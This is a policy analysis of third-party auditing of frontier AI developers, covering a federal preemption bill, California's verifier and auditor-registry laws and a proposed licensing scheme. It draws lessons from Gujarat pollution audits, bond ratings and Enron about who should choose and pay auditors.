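In return, the introduced bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. Despite the word "new," the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names three laws already on the books as targets: SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. If Congress had passed the bill in this form, the Illinois audit requirement could have ended before the first audit began, and California's new standards for verifiers would also have been at risk.

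Supporters of the override say that one strong rule is better than several different ones. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois law, but MLex (2026) reports that both want Congress to set baseline standards for audits. OpenAI's Chris Lehane argues that a federal system could set consistent rules for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. Critics worry about replacing existing state laws with federal rules that may prove weak. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the safety provisions in an earlier draft from the same sponsors the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged the draft harmful on balance because it would have overridden so many state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act's override is narrower than that draft's.

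The bill has made little progress. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte was hoping in September for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. In the November elections, Democrats won majorities in both chambers for the Congress that begins in January. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline, but not the full text, of a revised bill. It would override only state laws less protective than the federal one, and would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The bill lapses in early January if the current Congress does not pass it, so the sponsors will probably have to start again.

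Even under the revised version, the future of the Illinois audit would be uncertain, because someone would have to decide which law protects people more. The federal compliance audit gives auditors access to staff and systems and carries heavier fines. The Illinois audit covers more of what a company publishes, including its public statements about catastrophic risk. The answer might matter little, because SB 315 already lets developers comply by following a federal law instead. The state agency would first have to find that the federal law's audit and incident-reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to those in SB 315.

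## California: state standards for private verifiers

On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate the people who check AI systems, but neither law requires developers to hire them. Illinois, by contrast, will require an audit but lets the developer decide who is qualified to do it.

The state had come close to requiring audits twice before. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, recalls that Newsom vetoed tougher rules in 2024. The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required outside safety audits. An early version of SB 53, the disclosure law, included independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed them to satisfy opponents, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

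### The two laws

SB 813 creates an official status for expert auditors, called "independent verification organization". According to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will give this status to auditors that have shown they can assess the risks of an AI system and choose sound ways to measure them. Companies, non-profits, universities and individuals can apply, and must submit their qualifications and their proposed tests and methods.

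The agency must write the selection criteria and at least consider whether an applicant has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. A verifier may charge those companies market rates, but its pay can't depend on the result. The agency must also decide how to suspend or remove verifiers, taking into account false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. The working groups that advise it must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, so developers will have some say over who is qualified to assess them.

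The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules because the California Board of Accountancy already supervises them.

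Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the agency to finish its work on both well before the legal deadlines (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026).

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| What it creates | A state designation for expert verifiers | A public registry of auditors |
| Must auditors take part? | No | Yes, if they do covered audits |
| Must developers hire one? | No | No |
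| Main penalty for auditors | Loss of the designation | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General |
| Agency's deadline in the law | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| Deadline in the governor's order | 1 May 2027 | 1 December 2027 |

SB 813 defines a covered audit as a check of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor who checks whether a developer follows its published safety framework, as SB 53 requires, would probably have to register. A laboratory that tests whether a model can help someone make a virus more infectious probably would not, unless the test were part of a compliance audit.

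The agency will have to decide whether specialist evaluators such as METR can qualify as verifiers if they only study dangerous behaviour. SB 813 defines a verifier as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits, but another clause says a verifier need not audit compliance with state law to register.

The legislature weakened AB 1405 before passing it. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the signed version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while the audit is under way. An auditor can therefore apply for a job at a company days after giving it a favourable report, unless the agency treats that as a breach of the law's general independence rules.

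SB 813 also gives verifiers no right of access to a developer's models, documents or employees, and it does not require anyone to publish an assessment. Each verifier must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its own methods, governance and funding, but not on what it found at any company. Developers and verifiers still have to settle access and publication by contract.

### Regulatory markets and the lost liability shield

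SB 813 began as something closer to a "regulatory market", an idea that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark developed in work published in 2019 and 2023. In their scheme, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators that can show they will achieve it. Each AI company must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government checks their results and withdraws the licences of those that fail. Hadfield and Clark hoped this would draw on the technical skill of private firms, which governments often lack, while making oversight mandatory, unlike self-regulation.

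Under earlier versions of the bill, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each organization would have needed a plan to address risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape control. It would then have certified models and withdrawn the certificates of those that fell short.

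The draft replaced Hadfield and Clark's obligation with a reward. If someone sued over an injury or property damage that a certified model had caused, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. The plaintiff could still have won, but only with enough evidence to overcome the presumption.

That reward would have given developers a strong reason to hire a verifier, but also a reason to look for a lenient one, since any designated organisation's certificate would have counted equally in court. A mistaken certificate would have protected the developer and disadvantaged the person the model had harmed.

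Legislators dropped the presumption, the certificates and the Attorney General's role. They then considered a new state commission, which would have set minimum and advanced safety standards, according to a June 2026 California State Assembly analysis, but they dropped that too. Under the signed law, an existing agency selects verifiers but does not approve models, and it must publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

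A developer now gains little legal benefit from hiring a verifier. If someone sues the developer for harm, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A judge might well have considered the audit anyway, and a critical report could help the plaintiff if the developer ignored it. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the scheme as a voluntary framework in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

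The designation may be more useful in Illinois, where developers must be audited starting in 2028 but no public body approves auditors. If California meets the governor's deadline, it will have published its criteria by then. A developer could cite a California designation as evidence that its Illinois auditor is competent, and if the auditor had no designation, readers could ask why the developer chose it.

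### Insurers as customers

Insurance could give developers another reason to pay for audits. Before an insurer sets a price for covering a developer against claims, it wants to know how likely the developer's model is to cause harm. It could charge less for an audited model or refuse to cover an unaudited one. Unlike a developer shopping for a certificate, the insurer has a financial interest in an accurate audit, because it pays if a lenient auditor misses a fault that leads to a claim.

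Brundage and colleagues say insurers are among those who need to verify developers' safeguards, and suggest that insurers help pay for studies of how good audits are. They also want governments that buy AI to require frontier developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Two of the paper's many contributors work at the AI Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business that would benefit from such a rule.

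There is little public evidence so far that insurers require frontier developers to undergo audits as a condition of cover, though arguments for such a requirement are much easier to find. When the paper appeared in January, governments had yet to answer insurers' requests about excluding AI risks from their policies, and it urged them to do so "one way or the other". If insurers can exclude AI from ordinary policies, companies will have to buy special cover, and an insurer selling it could insist on an audit. But exclusions could also leave developers without an insurer to require one.

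Insurance is also poorly suited to the disasters that California's AI safety law is mainly about. Insurers normally estimate risk from past claims, and there are none for a model that helps someone start an epidemic. They also cap payouts. If a policy pays at most $100 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $200 million or $20 billion, so it has no financial reason to pay for an audit that would only reduce the damage from $20 billion to $200 million. Insurers are more likely to want audits for common, moderate harms, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files.

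### How deep an audit goes

California's designation will indicate that a verifier is competent, but one competent verifier may examine a company in much more depth than another. Brundage and colleagues propose four audit levels, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), to show readers how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | What the auditor examines | How much confidence it supports | Status |
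|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly a particular system, using information from the company | Limited, because the auditor takes much on trust | The best of current practice; proposed as the baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, and risks across the whole company | Greater, because the auditor relies less on the company's statements | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
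| AAL-3 | A wider range of systems and internal processes | High, with few assumptions left unchecked | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that a filter stops its chatbot from helping with biological weapons. At the first level, an auditor could attack the filter on a test version that the company supplies and report how often it failed, but would largely have to trust the company that customers get the same filter. At the second level, the auditor would check the deployed system, and could also look at whether staff can switch the filter off and whether the company uses an unfiltered version internally. Until the fourth level, the auditor could not rule out that the company had prepared convincing false records for the audit.

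Deeper audits also take longer, and the second level would take months. Because developers keep changing their systems, Brundage and colleagues want each report to state the conditions its findings depend on, and the findings to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Subjects that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, might need only periodic review. A new release or a serious incident would require a new review, and software would monitor the model for daily changes.

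The levels are useful because they prevent a shallow audit from passing for a deep one. But nobody has tested whether two auditors working at the same level would reach the same conclusion, and the paper presents the levels as a framework to develop further. The audits it proposes would also cover more than California's law on catastrophic risk does, including ordinary errors, data theft and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

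SB 813 lets applicants propose their own methods, so a verifier could adopt the levels now. The agency could also require every designated verifier to state the level of each audit in its report. But a verifier would still need the developer's cooperation to reach the second level.

### What the governor's experts recommended

In his September order, Newsom also asked for advice on whether to make outside checks compulsory. The questions included whether large developers should have to accept designated verifiers working inside their laboratories, and whether verifiers should check developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments against standards the verifiers themselves considered adequate.

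Hadfield was one of four experts who advised the agency. The others were the former White House officials Alondra Nelson and Jason Goldman and the Stanford professor Rob Reich, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and the governor released it two days later.

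It recommends replacing the voluntary scheme with a compulsory one. The state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, and developers would undergo independent testing while they train, develop and deploy a model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the verifiers would need a licence, turn the state's standards into test procedures and assess models continually. They would have "sufficient access" to the models and give state regulators their findings without redactions, which Illinois's law doesn't guarantee.

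The report therefore lets the state set the standard for an adequate audit and leaves verifiers to work out how to test for it. This is a safer division than the one the governor had asked about, because a verifier that chose its own standard could choose an easy one. It will be harder to write baseline standards precise enough to test. A rule that a developer must take "reasonable precautions", for example, would leave verifiers to decide almost everything.

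A verifier could carry out continual assessment with sufficient access by running tests over a secure connection, without working in the developer's office. But the investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned a good deal by questioning OpenAI's researchers in person, which a remote verifier would find harder. A law based on these recommendations should specify access to staff as well as to models.

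CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further recommendations. The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lacked independence or technical skill, and would consider assigning verifiers to developers itself. A surcharge on the fees developers pay verifiers would help fund CalCompute, a public computing service. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days and show that they could shut down their models in an emergency. The recommendations deal only with catastrophic risk, although some who helped write them argue that having accredited testers would make it easier to check for other harms later.

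This plan is much closer to Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market than SB 813 is, because it includes compulsory purchase, licences and state-set goals. The main exception is the idea of assigning verifiers, which would end the competition for clients that makes such a system a market.

None of the plan is law. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January. Becerra has promised to act quickly, but in the written statement quoted by CalMatters he mentions incident reporting and shutdown powers, not verification. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, welcomed the report for advancing the discussion of independent evaluation. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin strongly supports the plan and notes that Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both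 houses. Wiblin sees a court challenge as a bigger threat than an override by Congress.

### Competition and the threat of losing a licence

Verifiers that compete for developers' business may ask easier questions to win it. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this danger to the bond ratings market before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI labs.

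The usual remedy for lax verification is to revoke the verifier's licence. A verifier that overlooks a fault to please one client then risks losing all its clients. This deterrent is weaker when the verifier has few clients.

Suppose each client pays a verifier the same fee, and one of them will leave if the verifier is strict. With ten clients, a strict verifier keeps nine fees. A lenient one keeps all ten unless the state catches it and revocation leaves it with none. Counting only that year's income, a lenient verifier can expect to earn more than a strict one if the chance of being caught is below 10%. With two clients, the threshold is 50%. A verifier with a single client would lose its only fee by being strict, so the threat of revocation gives it no financial reason to be strict.

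The threat of losing a licence is likely to discipline AI verifiers less than it would auditors with hundreds of clients, because only a handful of companies build frontier models and many verifiers will have just one or two large clients. Some verifiers will still behave well because they care about their reputation or their mission, and losing a licence can cost them more than a year's income.

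The state also has to detect lenient verifiers. Disasters are rare, so a careless verifier could work for years before one of its clients caused a catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that would follow government-approved standards and could revoke accreditation. It is modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. Such a body could repeat part of an audit and compare the results. The unredacted findings that California's experts want regulators to receive would make this possible, but the yearly reports under SB 813 contain too little about individual audits.

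Under the current laws, the threat is weaker still. A verifier that loses its SB 813 designation can still assess models for any developer that hires it. Removal from the AB 1405 registry would bar it from covered audits, but only from 2029. The threat of revoking a compulsory licence would be stronger, but officials might hesitate to revoke one while qualified verifiers are scarce, because the verifier's clients could struggle to find another.

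## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Illinois will let each AI developer choose and pay its own auditor, and California's verifiers will also collect fees from the companies they assess. The Indian state of Gujarat had required factories to have pollution audits on much the same terms for over a decade before researchers measured how many of the reports were true.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

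In 1996 Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly audits for factories likely to pollute heavily, and a plant that filed no audit risked closure. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons of the year, measured the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sent the readings to the state regulator. The system had formal safeguards: audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, an auditor could lose it for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

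In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment that changed those terms. Working with the regulator, they took 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for a reformed audit.

| | Ordinary audit | Reformed audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
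| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Re-checks | None expected | Unannounced, on 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The re-checkers came from engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits. They repeated the auditor's measurements at the same spot, typically about ten days later. Near the end of the experiment, they also visited a sample of plants with ordinary audits so the researchers could check both kinds of audit report against independent readings.

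The ordinary reports were largely made up. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for fine particles in chimney gas, but re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention. Many auditors had probably measured little, since the usual fee did not cover the cost of taking and analysing the samples. Across all pollutants, the re-checks found 56% of readings within the limits, while the auditors reported a share about 29 percentage points higher. The reform cut these false reports of compliance by about 80%.

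Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more truthfully at plants under the reformed system. So the terms of the job mattered more than which firms took part.

Pollution also fell at the reformed plants, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). But the share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator's records suggest that plants cleaned up when they expected an honest report to lead to a penalty. The regulator used its severest measures, closure warnings and cutting off utilities, in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

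The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The accuracy bonus may have helped, because the pollution that auditors reported at reformed plants jumped when it began. The experiment also lasted only two years, and re-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300.

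Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and re-checks in a scheme dated January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study. National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment, but they leave fees to later guidelines. Another clause refers to audits that the project's owner assigns, so companies may keep some choice of auditor.

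Gujarat's old system required auditors to be certified and limited their repeat business, and Illinois requires neither for AI auditors. AI auditors still won't necessarily invent their results, because their work will get more scrutiny. Gujarat's auditors sold cheap reports that the regulator barely read, whereas journalists, rivals and other researchers will read an audit of OpenAI. An AI auditor also has a reputation to lose, although bond-rating agencies did too and still gave inflated ratings.

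### Bond ratings before 2008

A bond rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Rating agencies once sold these opinions to investors. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses the gap between the two dates to compare the agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P gave lower ratings. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. They rose only for bonds that posed a stronger conflict of interest, meaning those expected to bring larger fees or issued by weaker borrowers.

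Higher ratings can still be accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely predictors of default after issuers began to pay, possibly because paying clients share more information. An AI developer might likewise be more open with an auditor it hired than with one a regulator sent, which is a drawback of taking the choice away from developers.

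The arrangement failed badly with mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds that pay investors from bundles of home loans. An issuer could ask several agencies what rating they would give and hire the one that offered the best. S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government over inflated ratings of these securities (*Credit Rating Inflation*, 2025).

Lack of skill doesn't fully explain the inflation. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one rating agency where two teams judged complex debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them, and the difference between their judgments predicted later downgrades. A qualified AI verifier could also reach an accurate conclusion internally and publish a more lenient one.

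In 2008 New York's attorney general agreed with credit rating agencies that they would charge for their work upfront. An agency could then earn something even if the issuer disliked its opinion and went elsewhere. AI auditors could ask for the same term, which would protect their current fee but not their next contract.

Getting investors to pay for ratings again would be difficult, because one investor who buys a rating can pass it on to the rest. Getting readers to pay for AI audits would be even harder, because those audits mainly benefit the public.

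### Company accounts after Enron

When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, American law had for decades required listed companies to have their accounts audited. Enron also paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars in consulting fees. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client.

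Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The act also moved the hiring of the auditor from a company's executives to a committee of its board, though the company still pays the auditor. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms and punish bad work. The lead partner on each audit must now change every five years, but the company can keep the same firm indefinitely. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had argued for requiring companies to change firms, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

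Later research suggests that the inspections helped. In a 2016 paper, the accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some in countries that let the American inspectors in and others in countries that kept them out. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but the pattern fits what happened in Gujarat, where auditors also knew that someone might repeat their work.

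The effect of the consulting ban is harder to isolate, because the ban began to apply to all listed companies at about the same time as the Act's other changes.

### Choosing an auditor in a very small field

A law could assign auditors to AI developers by lottery, as Gujarat did with its plants, instead of letting developers choose. The lottery worked in Gujarat because the plants were similar and there were 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating its safety at specialist non-profits and government institutes. Apollo Research had about 15 to 20 staff.

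Perhaps only two or three organisations could do the deepest work on a single subject, such as whether a model could help build a biological weapon. Choosing an auditor at random from the whole field might mean that biologists are assigned to test a model for scheming. If the choice is limited to two suitable candidates, the developer faces little uncertainty because it can stay on good terms with both.

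The Gujarat reform barred plants from refusing or dismissing their assigned auditors, and this is the part that transfers best to AI. A regulator could apply the same rule by appointing each AI auditor for its expertise, publishing the reasons for its choice, and letting the developer object only to a conflict of interest. Unlike a lottery, though, appointment would let officials reward a friendly evaluator or punish a company they dislike. The regulator could reduce this risk by drawing lots when several candidates are equally qualified.

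Appointments should also last longer than in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when a client's affairs take time to learn, and a developer's training systems and internal tools certainly take time to learn. A fixed term of about three years would let the auditor use that knowledge without having to win the contract again each year.

Using two evaluators at once can also discourage a lenient report, because an evaluator that plays down a fault risks the other publishing it. In their public letter in September, evaluators suggested that companies admit several groups, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff, Jefferson Public Radio reports. But using two evaluators doubles the demand for people who are already scarce, so it makes most sense for questions with the gravest consequences.

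Anthropic (2026) proposes its own version of random assignment in a policy framework for governments. The company warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek whichever evaluator will ask the least of them. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and that highly rated ones "could be randomly assigned", particularly in high-stakes cases. The ratings would exclude incompetent evaluators, but they would also shrink an already small pool.

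The framework's milder main recommendation would require developers to engage a qualified evaluator, which leaves the choice with them unless a government adds the lottery. Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has the company select the outside reviewers of its risk reports, but Anthropic must first get approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board. This resembles the Sarbanes-Oxley solution, which moves the decision away from executives but keeps it within the company's governance.

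### Paying from a common pool

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, who compared AI evaluation with bond ratings, wants companies and governments to pool the money that pays evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie propose a similar plan in more detail. Each leading AI company would contribute a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, for example 0.05%. At the spending levels Koivula and Tlaie used in 2025, that came to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors.

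They were inspired by German boiler owners. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into TÜV, the family of inspection organisations that now tests cars and medical devices. The boiler owners had an advantage that AI developers lack, because their association insured the boilers it inspected and so lost money if it missed a fault.

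The sums look sufficient. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a second-level audit would cost $1 million or more, so even the smallest contribution would pay for several. Extra money would not immediately increase the number of qualified auditors, but a dependable income would let evaluators hire and train people before a developer offers a contract.

Anthropic's framework also recommends that governments fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding, and it lists a common industry fund as one possible safeguard of evaluators' independence. This position is significant coming from a developer, because pooling would remove the influence a developer gains by paying evaluators directly. But the framework is advice to governments and does not commit Anthropic to pay into a fund.

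A voluntary fund meant to keep assessors independent could also come to depend on its largest contributors. If one company supplied a third of the money, the fund's managers would hesitate to send it an assessor it disliked. Under a compulsory levy, companies could not threaten to withdraw their money. Sarbanes-Oxley funds its inspectors this way, through a fee on listed companies. Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including regulators, insurers and businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, but recommend none of them yet because so little evidence shows which works best.

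Pooling also leaves evaluators dependent on developers for access, as METR already is despite taking no fees for its risk assessments. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has heard evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in," and has asked what they avoid saying as a result. The quote is second-hand and the evaluators are unnamed, but it is consistent with METR's disclosures about its own incentives.

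Outsiders can't easily tell whether an evaluator has left out a criticism. Gujarat's researchers could catch false readings by measuring the same chimney again, but an evaluator who omits an awkward finding, or never asks the question that would have produced it, publishes no false claim for anyone to disprove.

A fund to pay evaluators would therefore solve only part of the problem if developers could still refuse them access. In Gujarat, auditors were paid from a pool, and plants had to accept the auditor assigned to them. An equivalent law for AI would require developers to give access to whichever evaluator the fund or regulator sent, and to let that evaluator return after a critical report.

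### Rotation and re-checks

Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to switch to assessing a different company after a set period, so that they don't become too close to the one they assess. Gujarat's experience suggests that rotation alone achieves little. Auditors there invented readings even under a three-year limit, because each new auditor also had to please the plant's operators.

Rotation can still help if the new auditor reviews the old one's work. In AI, however, two specialist evaluators might swap clients every few years, and each would have a reason to go easy on the other's work. They would also need months to learn about their new clients after each swap. Changing only the people who lead an audit, as Sarbanes-Oxley requires, would be less disruptive, but an organisation of 20 people has few who could take over.

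In a small field, re-checks work better if the regulator checks parts of every audit instead of a few whole audits. If the regulator repeats one audit in five, a dishonest auditor has an 80% chance of escaping a re-check. If it instead gives each finding in every audit a 20% chance of a re-check, and a report contains ten false findings, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

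The re-checker would need the same access as the auditor and a stored copy of the tested model, because the version in use may have changed. Government institutes could do the re-checks and not compete for the audits themselves, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. They could repeat some of the tests, or compare a sample of the auditor's statements with the company's logs.

Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder to copy for AI, because two careful evaluators can honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous, while two instruments at the same chimney should give similar readings. A bonus should depend only on findings with a checkable answer, such as whether the company ran a promised test or how often a filter failed. If it also depended on judgments about risk, auditors would have a reason to guess what whoever rechecks their work would think.

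### Other business and shares

Andersen's consulting work for Enron is a good argument for banning AI auditors from selling other services to the developers they audit. Disqualifying auditors for any past contract would go too far, because it would rule out most experienced evaluators. India's 2025 rules are more practical. They bar auditors from checking work that they or their firm did, but exempt earlier audits and independent reviews. Under a similar AI rule, METR could still audit OpenAI despite having reviewed it before, but Goodfire, which is helping OpenAI monitor and correct models during training, could not audit the methods it helped build.

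Owning shares in a developer can also give an auditor a conflict of interest. Many people qualified to audit a developer used to work for one, and Koivula and Tlaie point out that they may hold shares they cannot yet sell. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewing organisations that have a financial interest in the company, and applies the same rule to the individual reviewers and everyone above them in the organisation. Illinois also bans financial interests between auditor and developer.

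Neither rule covers an auditor who owns shares in a rival. A former Anthropic employee who still held Anthropic stock could gain from a harsh report on OpenAI. There are so few developers that most of this auditor's work would involve a direct competitor of Anthropic. Banning auditors from owning shares in any frontier developer would cover this case, but it would exclude some of the people who know most about how these companies work. Regulators could give new auditors time to sell their shares, and let those who cannot yet sell advise on technical questions but not write the findings.

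## The arguments for a legal duty and for voluntary arrangements

Few people in the debate oppose outside audits of AI. Saxena reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, sees support for third-party auditing among large developers and safety advocates. OpenAI has endorsed a plan to require such audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Jefferson Public Radio reports that about three in four Californians said in a survey this spring that government should require testing of advanced models. People disagree about how much the law should specify rather than leave to voluntary agreement.

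### Harm that falls on outsiders

If a model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims will never have dealt with the model's developer. The Institute for Law and AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) points out that developers and their customers can divide liability by contract, but third parties have no such contract. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore spend too little on preventing harm to third parties.

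A hypothetical example shows how much more society can gain from an audit than the developer does. An audit costs $5 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion harm from 3% to 2%, which saves society $10 million on average. But the developer would have to pay for only a fifth of the harm, so the audit saves the developer only $2 million on average, and the developer declines it.

A developer that cares only about money will buy the audit if

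share of the harm it pays × fall in probability × size of the harm > cost of the audit.

Here, the developer's share would have to exceed one half. Changes to liability or insurance alter the sum as follows.

| Who pays for the harm | Average saving from the audit | Does anyone buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer pays a fifth | $2 million | No |
| The developer pays all of it | $10 million | Yes |
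| The developer pays a fifth and four rivals pay a tenth each | $6 million between them | Yes, if they share the cost |
| The developer owes all of a $100 billion harm but has only $20 billion; the audit lowers the chance by 0.01 percentage points | $2 million | No |
| The same, but the developer must insure the whole $100 billion | $10 million for the insurer | Yes, if the premium falls by more than $5 million |

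According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, American courts make developers pay for harm only if they skipped a well-established precaution and the victim can prove it would have prevented the harm. A new technology has few such precautions, so developers may pay for little of the harm they cause. Legislators could make them pay for more. The Institute for Law and AI favors this approach because liability grows with the risk and lets companies choose their own precautions. But even under full liability, a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

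If rivals had to share the cost, each developer would have a reason to monitor the others. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that AI companies might then set up a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done.

Ordinary insurance doesn't close the gap by itself, because an insurer that covers a fifth of the harm also saves only $2 million. Insurance helps when the law requires cover for more than the developer could pay. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative to verifiers that developers choose, since insurers risk their own money. An insurer may also value precautions that no single client would buy. The institute compares this to fire insurance, where making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, and a company that insures the whole street benefits from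 all of that protection.

Insurers cannot see which models a client runs or whether its safeguards exist, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to check such things. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) therefore expect independent verification to come first and an insurance market to follow. This makes insurance a weaker substitute for an audit requirement, at least for the next few years.

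The theory predicts too little auditing rather than none, and events in 2026 fit that reasonably well. Developers repeatedly gave METR access without being legally required to. A good reputation is worth money, and in the example another $3 million of benefit would let the developer break even. But reputation mainly rewards audits that go well. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises an Apollo Research essay, which notes that developers already look for faults that make their products worse. Developers have the least reason to look for the faults that outsiders are most needed to find.

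By the same calculation, requiring the audit by law would waste money if it lowered the chance of harm by less than half a percentage point. An audit might prevent no harm at all if it only confirmed that a developer had run a useless test on its model.

### Terms set by the company under review

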